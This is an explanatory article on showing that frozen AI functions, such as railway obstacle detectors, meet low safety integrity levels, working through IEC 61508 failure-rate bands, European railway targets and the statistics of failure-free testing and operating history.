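# Showing that an AI function fails rarely enough: testing and operating history at low safety integrity levels

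## Failure rates, safety integrity levels and AI functions

Functional safety deals with equipment that protects people only as long as it works, such as the light curtain that stops a press when a hand reaches in, or the signalling that keeps two trains apart. No such equipment works every time, so engineers set a limit on how often it may fail in a way that can cause harm, and then have to show that it stays within that limit. The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. Railways, process plants and machine builders have their own versions. These standards use four classes of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4.

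Trained models are now candidates for some of these protective tasks. An AI function is a safety-related task, such as detecting a person on the track, performed by a trained model that does not change during operation. Nobody has written down the rule such a model uses to distinguish a person from a signal post, so engineers cannot show that the model will work by checking the rule against a specification. They can test the model and record its performance in service. The lowest failure rate that this evidence can support depends first on what the limits mean and where they come from.

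### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses an obstacle detector for a driverless freight train running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary European lines, where there can be people, animals and fallen trees on the track. GoA 4 is the highest grade of automation, with no driver or other staff on board. Cameras film the line ahead, software checks the images for obstacles, and the train reacts if one is detected.

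The analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to an accident. Here the hazard is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The opposite error, braking for a shadow, causes delay but is not a dangerous failure. Only dangerous failures count towards a SIL, so only missed obstacles are counted here.

Whether a mistake is dangerous depends on what the train does with the output. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), by EPSF, the French public body for rail safety, gives the example of a camera system that reports no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes hard for the human, the animal, the tree and the rock. For smoke it speeds up, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a rock for an animal therefore doesn't affect the train's response, but mistaking a person for smoke makes it speed up and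 could kill them. The model's overall accuracy, which developers usually quote, is thus a poor measure of its safety here.

The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest acceptable hourly rate of the hazardous situation. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one missed obstacle in ten million hours, reasoning that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They took the figure from earlier research, and ATO-RISK, a German project on driverless trains, concluded that this was the strictest level that should apply. The figure does not come from a railway standard, because the standards of the time did not cover driverless operation on open lines.

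The railway is mainly responsible for setting the THR. In the European standard EN 50126-2, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the railway companies assess the risk and treat the new system as a black box, considering only what can go wrong at its boundary. The supplier then shows that the internal design meets the resulting requirements. The THR is therefore the same whether the supplier builds the function from relays or from a neural network.

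Several functions can contribute to one hazard, so engineers divide the THR among them. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which determines its SIL. Gleirscher and colleagues define their hazard so narrowly that the whole THR is assigned to the detector. If they had chosen the wider hazard "the train does not brake for an obstacle", the detector would have shared the THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour with the equipment that transmits and carries out the brake command. An even split would have left the detector 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

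### The two tables of bands

IEC 61508 has one table for functions that operate continuously or are called upon more than once a year. Its measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
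| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The times assume one unit running continuously. A fleet of a hundred trains accumulates the same operating hours a hundred times faster, which makes a failure once in 1,140 years a practical concern. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one, so the freight-train detector needs SIL 3 if its rate must stay below 10⁻⁷. A TFFR of 5 × 10⁻⁸ also falls in the SIL 3 band.

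Other functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, may not be needed for years, so failures per hour would be an odd way to describe them. For functions with at most one demand a year, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
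| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Which table applies depends on how often the function has to act, even if its electronics run continuously. An airbag's control unit runs whenever the car does, but the airbag rarely has to inflate. The tables are also more consistent with each other than they first appear. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten fails about once in 10⁵ hours. That rate, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the hourly table.

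The obstacle detector shows why one has to keep the two measures separate. It monitors the line continuously, but it can only miss an obstacle when there is one. Its dangerous failure rate is therefore the rate of encounters times the probability of missing an obstacle. Suppose a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows the detector to miss one obstacle in 10,000, and the upper limit of SIL 1 allows it to miss one in a hundred. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, both allowances would be ten times smaller. An encounter every 1,000 hours is about nine a year, so the hourly table applies, even though a tester would measure a probability per obstacle. A CENELEC annex on common mistakes in quantification includes mixing failure rates with probabilities.

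### The European railway targets

In the European Union, companies that change a railway system must follow the common safety method, a legally binding procedure for assessing risk. They can justify a risk by applying an established code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. For driverless trains on open lines, they mostly end up estimating it explicitly. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), a study from the EU's rail research programme, examined the modules that drive an automatic train, handle incidents and store data. It found no similar system that it could use as a reference for any of its hazards. Driverless metros run in surroundings too different from the main line to serve as one.

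For explicit estimation the law supplies numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two design targets for failures of electronic functions:

- 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, if the failure could credibly lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several;
- 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

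"Directly" means that nothing else has to fail. A company that meets the target does not have to reduce that risk further. Other member states cannot demand more as a condition of recognising the system, although a country may set a stricter target through a formally notified national rule. The first target is at the edge of the SIL 4 band, where the table ends.

A company can justify a less strict target in two ways. If the failure does not lead directly to the accident, the company can demonstrate that barriers provide the same level of safety. A barrier is a technical or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that makes the hazard rarer or its consequences milder. The company can also demonstrate, for a specific hazard, that the member state's existing level of safety can be maintained with the less strict target. EPSF concludes from this second rule that the real minimum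 is to keep safety from getting worse.

A function whose failure could kill can still end up at a low SIL if independent barriers stop most of its dangerous failures from becoming accidents. If they stop 99 of every 100, a target of 10⁻⁷ relaxes to 10⁻⁵ and the function needs only SIL 1. To relax a target of 10⁻⁹ to the same level, they would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000. Europe's Rail uses this method. It takes the legal targets as initial TFFRs, adds targets of 10⁻⁶ for accidents that can only injure and 10⁻⁵ for those that can cause at most a minor injury, and then relaxes the targets to account for barriers such as automatic train protection, which brakes a speeding train whatever the driving module does. The study assumes that its barriers are fully independent of the modules they back up.

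Automatic train protection does not help an obstacle detector, because it supervises speed and permission to proceed but does not detect obstacles such as trees. Fences or a low speed might help, but any credit claimed for them must be justified. The designers of the automatic train had assumed that the driving module needed only Basic Integrity, a class below SIL 1, but the safety analysts could not confirm this. Uncertainty in a handful of inputs to a risk analysis can also change the result by more than a factor of ten, which is the width of a SIL band.

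### Random and systematic failures

So far a failure has been something that happens at some rate, which is a fair description for hardware. A relay contact welds shut or a camera chip dies at a moment nobody can predict, but across thousands of identical parts these failures, called random failures, occur at a steady rate. Manufacturers can measure that rate, and engineers can use it in a fault tree, a diagram of how the failures of parts combine into the hazard.

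Systematic failures come from a fault present from the start, such as one in the specification, design or installation. The European Commission defines them as failures that occur repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February does so every time that date occurs and on no other day.

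For this reason the standards set no failure rate for software, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains. Given the same input in the same state, a program returns the same output, so there seems to be nothing for a probability to describe. The standards instead prescribe a way of working, consisting of documented requirements, reviews, independent checks and tests that become more thorough as the SIL rises. At a low SIL, testers may only have to run every branch of the code, while at a high SIL they may have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Similarly, European railway law requires a company both to show that it meets the numerical target and to control systematic faults through processes that match the target.

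The freight-train analysis follows this convention almost exactly. Gleirscher and colleagues require SIL 4 development for the detector's software and then assume that no systematic faults are left in it. This assumption is a rule more than a finding, because a SIL 4 process does not yield a measured failure rate. They keep only random hardware failures and one type of systematic failure in the fault tree. The perception part may still systematically fail to recognise certain obstacles, and they want a probability for that.

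### Why a trained model has a failure probability

The exception exists because good workmanship gives less assurance with a trained model. According to EPSF, a conventional algorithm gives the expected result if its rules are complete and the computer executes them correctly. A trained model can be wrong even when the computer executes it perfectly, because training may set its parameters badly. The type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between, for instance, clear signals and all others. The training images may lack situations that occur on the line, or training may settle on a solution that is worse than the best available. A code review will not find these problems, because they are not coding errors.

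Kläs and colleagues argue that developers should therefore accept that some systematic faults remain in the model and estimate how likely it is that one of them becomes active. The model stays deterministic. What varies is the input. Write D for the set of inputs on which the model fails dangerously. Once training has stopped, D is fixed: an image in it produces a failure every time, an image outside it never does. But nobody chooses which image the camera takes next. Weather, light, season and the habits of trespassers decide that, and they decide it by something close to chance. If Q(x) is the probability that input x turns up in service, then

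probability of dangerous failure = the sum of Q(x) over all inputs x in D.

The distribution Q is the operational profile. A model's failure probability is defined only for a given profile, because the model itself determines only which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses one person in 100 in fog and one in 100,000 in clear air. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters, the detector misses about one person in 9,000 overall. On a coast where fog accounts for 20% of encounters, the same detector misses about one in 500.

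This reasoning also applies to conventional programs, since a program with a bug has a failure probability that depends on the inputs it receives. Kläs and colleagues apply it to trained models in particular for practical reasons. Residual faults are likely in such models, and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults become active.

Their example is a model that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. They allow it to miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence in the result. With 100,000 representative test images of stop signs, the model would have to miss fewer than 149. This is stricter than 0.2% of the images, which would be 200, because a model may do better on the test sample by chance than it would on the road. Even so, the target is much less strict than SIL 1. A car that meets one stop sign an hour would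 miss one every 500 hours on average, which is 200 times the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows. Other parts of the car would have to make up the difference, for instance by combining the camera with other sources of information.

The test covers only German streets, but cars also drive in other countries. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that the model fails on every input from outside its intended scope. The calculation needs this worst-case assumption because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the scope. If 0.05% of inputs come from outside, the permitted miss rate inside the scope falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. Estimating that 0.05% usually requires expert judgement as well as statistics.

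D and Q can also change after the tests. Retraining changes D, so the old test results are for a different model. EPSF wants learning frozen when a model enters service, though its stated reason is that investigators must be able to replay an incident. The profile, Q, is harder to keep constant because sensors age and a railway may install signal gantries of a design absent from the training images. EPSF therefore asks for monitoring. It leaves open how to demonstrate that a data set represents the real line and how many tests are needed to support a given safety target.

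## How many failure-free hours each level demands

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 offers guidance on existing software with a history of use, such as operating systems and compilers. India adopted Part 7 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). For each SIL, a table in the annex gives the number of hours the software must run, or demands it must handle, without failing. SIL 2 takes 30 million hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. A program developed to SIL 1 could move up to SIL 2 after enough successful operation in many applications.

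The annex does not mention trained models, but its arithmetic does not depend on how the software works internally. It therefore applies to any AI function that stays fixed, keeps the same operational profile and fails at a steady rate.

### The formula behind the table

Suppose an AI function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, regardless of what happened before. If we divide a period of T hours into n short intervals, the chance of getting through one interval without a dangerous failure is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches exp(−λT).

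A function that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without failing, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. The chance of running for 300,000 hours without failing is only 5%.

Now let λ be the highest rate that the railway can tolerate. A function exactly at this limit completes T hours without failure with probability exp(−λT), and a worse function does so less often. The railway picks T so that this probability is at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. That gives

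T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ.

To show that the function's failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, the railway needs 3.0/λ failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 4.6/λ for 99%. At 95% confidence, it will accept an inadequate function at most one time in twenty.

For functions that act on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on demand. The same reasoning gives

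n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), or roughly −ln(1 − C) / p when p is small.

To show at 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than one demand in 100, a tester needs 299 successes by the exact formula and 300 by the approximation.

The test also rejects many adequate functions. A function whose true failure rate is a third of the limit has a 37% chance of completing the 3/λ hours without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. For a 95% chance of passing, a supplier would need a function whose failure rate is about a sixtieth of the limit.

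### A fleet of 100 trains

A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year with the same frozen model accumulates 500,000 hours a year. The table shows how long the fleet must run without a dangerous failure if the function only has to stay below the upper limit of each SIL band.

| SIL | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | 100 trains, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
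| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 7 months |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 60 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 600 years |

One operator could collect the evidence needed for SIL 1. Doing the same for SIL 2 is conceivable, but it would take six years, during which nobody could retrain the model, even if a much better one became available. The evidence for SIL 3 would take longer to collect than most trains stay in service.

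At SIL 1, the time needed to collect the failure-free hours depends on the size of the fleet. A single train would need 60 years, and a test unit running day and night would need 34. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, reported that many members of the national standards committees believed testing could not verify a software SIL above 1, and in practice could not verify SIL 1 either. He proposed new software levels that testers could check, the lowest of them at about 10⁻³ failures per hour, which takes 3,000 failure-free hours. The present limit of SIL 1 would have become his third level. Ladkin converted the hours into years for one unit under test, and the pessimism about SIL 1 is reasonable on that basis, but a fleet that is already running can collect the hours sooner.

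The same fleet also produces failures faster. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 trains may have five dangerous failures a year and still satisfy SIL 1, which is tolerable only where other barriers stop nearly all of them from causing accidents. During the first seven months, the railway does not know whether the function meets even this limit, so a driver or an older system has to remain in charge.

### Why published figures for SIL 1 differ by a factor of ten

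Annex D gives 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 at 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 3 × 10⁵, and *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same smaller figures for each level. All three use the formula correctly, but Annex D's hours show that the failure rate is below the strict edge of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁶ per hour, while the two papers' hours show that it is below the lenient edge, 10⁻⁵ per hour. The numbers of demands for SIL 1 differ in the same way, with 300 in the annex and 30 in the papers.

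The annex does not explain its choice. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, works through the table and offers two guesses. The standard's writers may have been cautious, or they may have assumed that the software is one component of a safety function and should use up only a tenth of the function's permitted failure rate. If the second guess is right, someone assessing a complete function could use the lenient edge, but the annex's text supports neither guess.

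If a risk analysis has set a specific failure-rate limit, it is better to use that limit. Analog Devices gives the example of a SIL 2 function with a limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It needs about 5.7 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, whereas the annex would require 30 million. If only the SIL is known, the minimum requirement is to show a failure rate below the upper limit of that SIL's band. For SIL 1 this limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, since any lower rate belongs to SIL 1 or better. A function that meets the annex's requirement for SIL 1 has a demonstrated failure rate below the upper limit of SIL 2.

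For functions that act on demand, the 30 demands at the least strict end of SIL 1 are too few to use the annex's formula, which requires more than 100 test cases.

The choice of edge affects the required hours more than the choice of confidence level. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses 70% confidence in its own proven-in-use table, which reduces the factor from 3 to 1.2. Going from 70% to 99% confidence multiplies the hours by less than four, while moving from the lenient edge to the strict one multiplies them by ten. A claim of "SIL 1 by operating history" therefore means little until the claimant states the rate. This ambiguity has lasted a long time. In the talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) complained that the annex had not changed in nearly twenty years. The remaining calculations here use the lenient edge.

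### What one or two failures add

A single failure does not have to end the exercise. If the railway allows for one, it needs a period so long that a function at the limit would have at most one failure only 5% of the time. The condition is

exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05,

which gives λT = 4.7. Allowing two failures adds a term (λT)²/2 inside the bracket and raises the factor to 6.3. In general the factor is half of a value from the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical table, with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom for f failures.

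For the 100 trains at SIL 1, one failure extends the period from 7 months to 11, and two failures extend it to 15. At SIL 2, one failure extends it from six years to nine and a half, and two extend it to more than twelve. The extra time is moderate because a function failing at exactly the limit would have three failures on average in the original 3/λ hours, so seeing only one or two in a somewhat longer period is still evidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

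The railway has to decide before the test starts how many failures it will allow. If it starts with the 300,000-hour test and extends it to 470,000 hours only when a failure occurs, a function whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Some engineers reject any permitted number of systematic failures. As Analog Devices describes their view, the supplier should correct the cause of any such failure and start counting again from zero. This is burdensome with a trained model, because correcting the cause usually means retraining. The railway can keep a model with a known weakness and run it for a few more months, or improve it and lose the failure-free hours already counted.

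Measuring failure-free hours also requires deciding what counts as a failure. Ladkin would count every failure, because the software alone doesn't determine which ones are dangerous. A railway that tests a complete function and knows how the train responds to each output can count only the dangerous ones, since the hourly limits apply only to dangerous failures.

### Two papers from 1993

Aircraft engineers knew this arithmetic long before anyone proposed neural networks for trains. Two independently written papers from 1993 set out its consequences for software whose failure could crash an airliner.

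*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is not enough to distinguish a good system from a bad one. In the paper's example, a test with a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the target and a 1% risk of accepting one that is ten times worse has to continue until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

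Butler and Finelli judge it infeasible to measure software failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call "ultrareliability". Their verdict does not cover rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour, which they call "moderate reliability", although the paper's title can give the impression that nobody can ever measure software reliability. SIL 3 and SIL 4 fall in the ultrareliability range, and SIL 1 and SIL 2 fall in the moderate range.

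Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a question closer to what a passenger would want to know: after a period without failure, how likely is another? They answered it with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer begins with no preference, treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the belief in a rate λ has the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over this belief gives

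chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand without failure, and the same holds for a hundred million.

After 300,000 failure-free hours, the same starting belief gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but only a 50% probability that the next 300,000 hours will also be failure-free. Both hold because "below 10⁻⁵" includes rates only just below it, at which a second failure-free period is very unlikely. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of one is 74%. For the train operator, seven failure-free months give an 88% chance that the eighth will be failure-free too. Being 95% sure of a further period without failure requires a failure-free record 19 times as long as that period.

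An observer with a strong prior belief can be more optimistic, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and is prepared to test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Both papers also cover programs that developers keep correcting as failures appear. The mean time between failures then grows, and statistical models can extrapolate the growth. But testing tends to reveal the large faults first, and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems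 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to the debugging record of an experimental program and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, the last of which would take 340,000 years to find.

A correction can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the corrected program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. This supports restarting the count of failure-free hours after retraining, because retraining can change how a model responds to images unrelated to the fault.

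### Ways to get by with fewer hours

Accelerated testing is the most promising shortcut for some AI functions but useless for others, depending on how many inputs a function receives in an hour of service and how long each takes to test. Butler and Finelli calculated the effect for their aircraft target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would still need a million years of testing. The test would take 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They warned that the application fixes the input rate, that slower systems usually perform longer computations, and that someone must also decide whether each answer was right. Ladkin similarly holds that statistical evaluation works for a reactor shutdown that must succeed 999 times in 1,000, but not for an airliner's flight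 controls.

An obstacle detector has features of both, since its camera delivers many images a second but only encounters with obstacles count. At the earlier example's rate of one encounter every 1,000 hours, 300,000 hours of service contain about 300 encounters. Staging 300 representative encounters without a miss gives the same evidence for SIL 1 and takes 150 hours, at half an hour each. SIL 2 would take 3,000 encounters (1,500 hours), and SIL 3 would take 30,000 (15,000 hours).

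This shorter test requires the tester to know the encounter rate. If obstacles turn up every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the same 300 successes support a claim of only 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which falls short of even SIL 1. The staged encounters must also resemble those in service, with each type in the same proportion.

The tester also cannot count each image as a separate trial, because the formula assumes that trials are independent. A hundred pictures of one walker, taken within ten seconds, are close to a single trial. A worked example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text cautiously counts only 75,000 of a program's 7.5 million runs at several installations, assuming that only one run in a hundred satisfies the conditions.

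Simulation removes the limit on the number of trials. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, accepts that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubt is about the equipment that feeds in the inputs and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator renders fog so badly that it hides a weakness of the detector, a million more runs will not change that chance. This is a serious restriction for a model that works on camera images, since small differences between rendered and real images may affect what it recognises.

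The fleet example adds up hours from units running in parallel, which is arithmetically sound. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use in their field, where fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that more than ten could rarely be tested at once. Copies of a trained model cost almost nothing, and a frozen model does not wear out, so a hundred copies running for an hour can be worth as much as one copy running for a hundred hours. They are worth less if they all receive the same inputs. A hundred trains in one snowstorm all run in similar conditions, and seven months of operation may miss the winter altogether. If the cameras were new at the start, none is older than seven months at the end, so the record provides no evidence about a lens after five years of dirt and vibration. The annex allows operators to add up hours from several sites only under conditions on the software version,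 the operational profile and the reporting of failures.

Engineers might also hope to achieve a very low failure rate by combining several versions of a program, each written by a different team. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they should fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of joint failure were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Littlewood and Strigini expect joint failures even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

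If a developer has a good record with earlier products, it seems reasonable to count that as some evidence for the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Adding such a record to a long failure-free test gives more confidence than the test alone, though not dramatically more. Formal proofs help with some programs, but a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and nobody has a complete description of what a person on the track looks like.

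None of this sets one numerical limit for all systems, because what a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do. Other writers have said that the 1993 paper set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed one. Requirements had meanwhile become even harder to verify by testing. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newer British reactor design called for 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free demands.

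The alternative is to design the plant to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so designers had to provide separate safety mechanisms as well. If independent barriers allow a detector's limit to be relaxed from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the 100 trains need seven months of failure-free operation instead of 60 years. The railway must then also produce evidence that the barriers work and that they do not fail in the same conditions as the detector.

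## An operating system with 10^8 failure-free hours

The formula for failure-free hours assumes a steady failure rate, and anyone who uses it has to show that the rate is steady. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a scenario that safety assessors often meet. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system, one designed to respond within set times. The function works continuously, and the client has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours in which the operating system never failed. Ten thousand devices running day and night would take a little over a year to produce such a record.

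The client's 10⁸ hours are more than three times the 3 × 10⁷ hours needed for SIL 3 at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were at the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of running 10⁸ hours without a failure would be exp(−10), about one in 22,000. Annex D's stricter figure is 3 × 10⁸ hours, but Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the client has enough. They still reject the claim, because the client has not shown that the formula applies to these hours.

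### From hours to runs

The formula treats failures as a Poisson process, in which the chance of failing in the next hour is the same however long the system has been running. Ladkin argues that an operating system's chance of failing changes as it runs. It almost never fails in the first microseconds after start-up, since otherwise nobody could use it. But once it has entered a sequence of steps that ends in a crash, it is certain to fail within microseconds.

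Ladkin concedes that someone could probably find a way around this example. An outside observer does not know when such a sequence has begun, so the failure rate averaged over many devices may still be steady. Slow changes are a bigger problem. Suppose the operating system gradually loses memory and crashes after running for 200 days. If the client's devices restart every week, the 10⁸ hours consist of about 600,000 runs, none longer than a week. The crash would never appear in that record, but it would happen in a plant that runs the system all year without restarting.

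The alternative is to treat each whole run, from start-up to shutdown, as one trial. The runs then form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. If each run lasted 1,000 hours, the client has 100,000 successful runs, which support a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run. That is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as before. But the input to a single trial is now everything the operating system received during the run, in order and with its timing. The client must have logged all of it and must show that future runs will have the same distribution of inputs.

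Ladkin and Littlewood consider this close to impossible. The same sequence of inputs almost never occurs twice, so the record contains only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. They conclude that exactly these sequences would have to occur in the new use. That conclusion is too strong, because a random sample is evidence about the distribution it came from even if no item in it recurs. For example, three hundred encounters with people on the track are evidence about the next encounter, although no two people look alike. If past inputs had to recur exactly, no amount of testing would support a claim about any function that works on camera images.

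In practice, the client still cannot compare how often each sequence occurs in the old and new uses if every sequence occurs only once. An operating system also runs whatever programs its users install, so its inputs can change completely from one customer to the next. Annex D nevertheless recommends its method as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, a recommendation that Ladkin called "woefully misleading" in a 2016 talk.

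Independent trials also need to start from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the leftover contents to seed its random-number generator. According to a story they repeat, someone once added code to clear this memory, and the generator and some important kernel functions stopped working properly. A correct Linux system therefore starts each run with traces of the previous one, so the runs are not strictly independent. Ladkin accepts that the argument could plausibly be repaired. One way might be to treat the leftover memory as another random input.

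Other software meets the condition easily. Some nuclear protection systems read their sensors for a short time, act if necessary and then return to a fixed initial state. Ladkin and Littlewood also discuss a function that reacts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to store earlier readings, but engineers can split it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that responds to the result. The second part needs no memory, so its responses count as separate trials.

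A frozen model that processes each image separately also needs no memory. A model that tracks objects across several images needs memory, but a tester can treat each encounter as one trial if nothing from one encounter affects the next. In this respect, many AI functions suit the statistics better than an operating system does.

### Failures, versions and hidden influences

The record must also be complete. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) requires perfect detection of failures and exactly the same software throughout. If the test plan had allowed for failures, the client could have had four in 10⁸ hours and still shown a rate below 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. But if the log misses failures, the client can't tell from it how many are missing. Analog Devices notes that backup equipment can hide a failure and that users tend to tolerate software glitches without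 reporting them. If the supplier issued several versions during the period, only the hours run on the version being offered count.

Even a complete record of normal operation can omit an input that matters. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, which gives technicians access to internal data and stops the software's normal function. The supplier knows the combination, but the client may not, and the supplier's operating records usually leave out maintenance sessions. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client whose new application matches the recorded inputs in every way except that it occasionally produces this combination. If that happens once in 10,000 hours, the function fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is a thousand times the SIL 3 limit and ten times the SIL 1 limit, and the records of the 10⁸ hours contain no evidence of it.

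In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, nobody knew about the dangerous input, unlike in the maintenance example. The developer of a moderately critical application assured its assessors that the software did not depend on GPS, the satellite navigation system. The software did not need location data, the developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS, and it used no external functions known to rely on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Satellite signals had presumably been available throughout its earlier use, so more hours of the same use would not have revealed the problem.

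### A reliable sensor in a harsher plant

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) describes a fictional case in which every step seems reasonable. A supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, all running version 1.4 of its software. Together they have run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1 even at 99% confidence. A new customer wants the sensor for a SIL 1 function. Some of its supporting chips are no longer made, so the supplier fits replacements and shows, with extensive documentation, that they execute the old instructions exactly as the old chips did.

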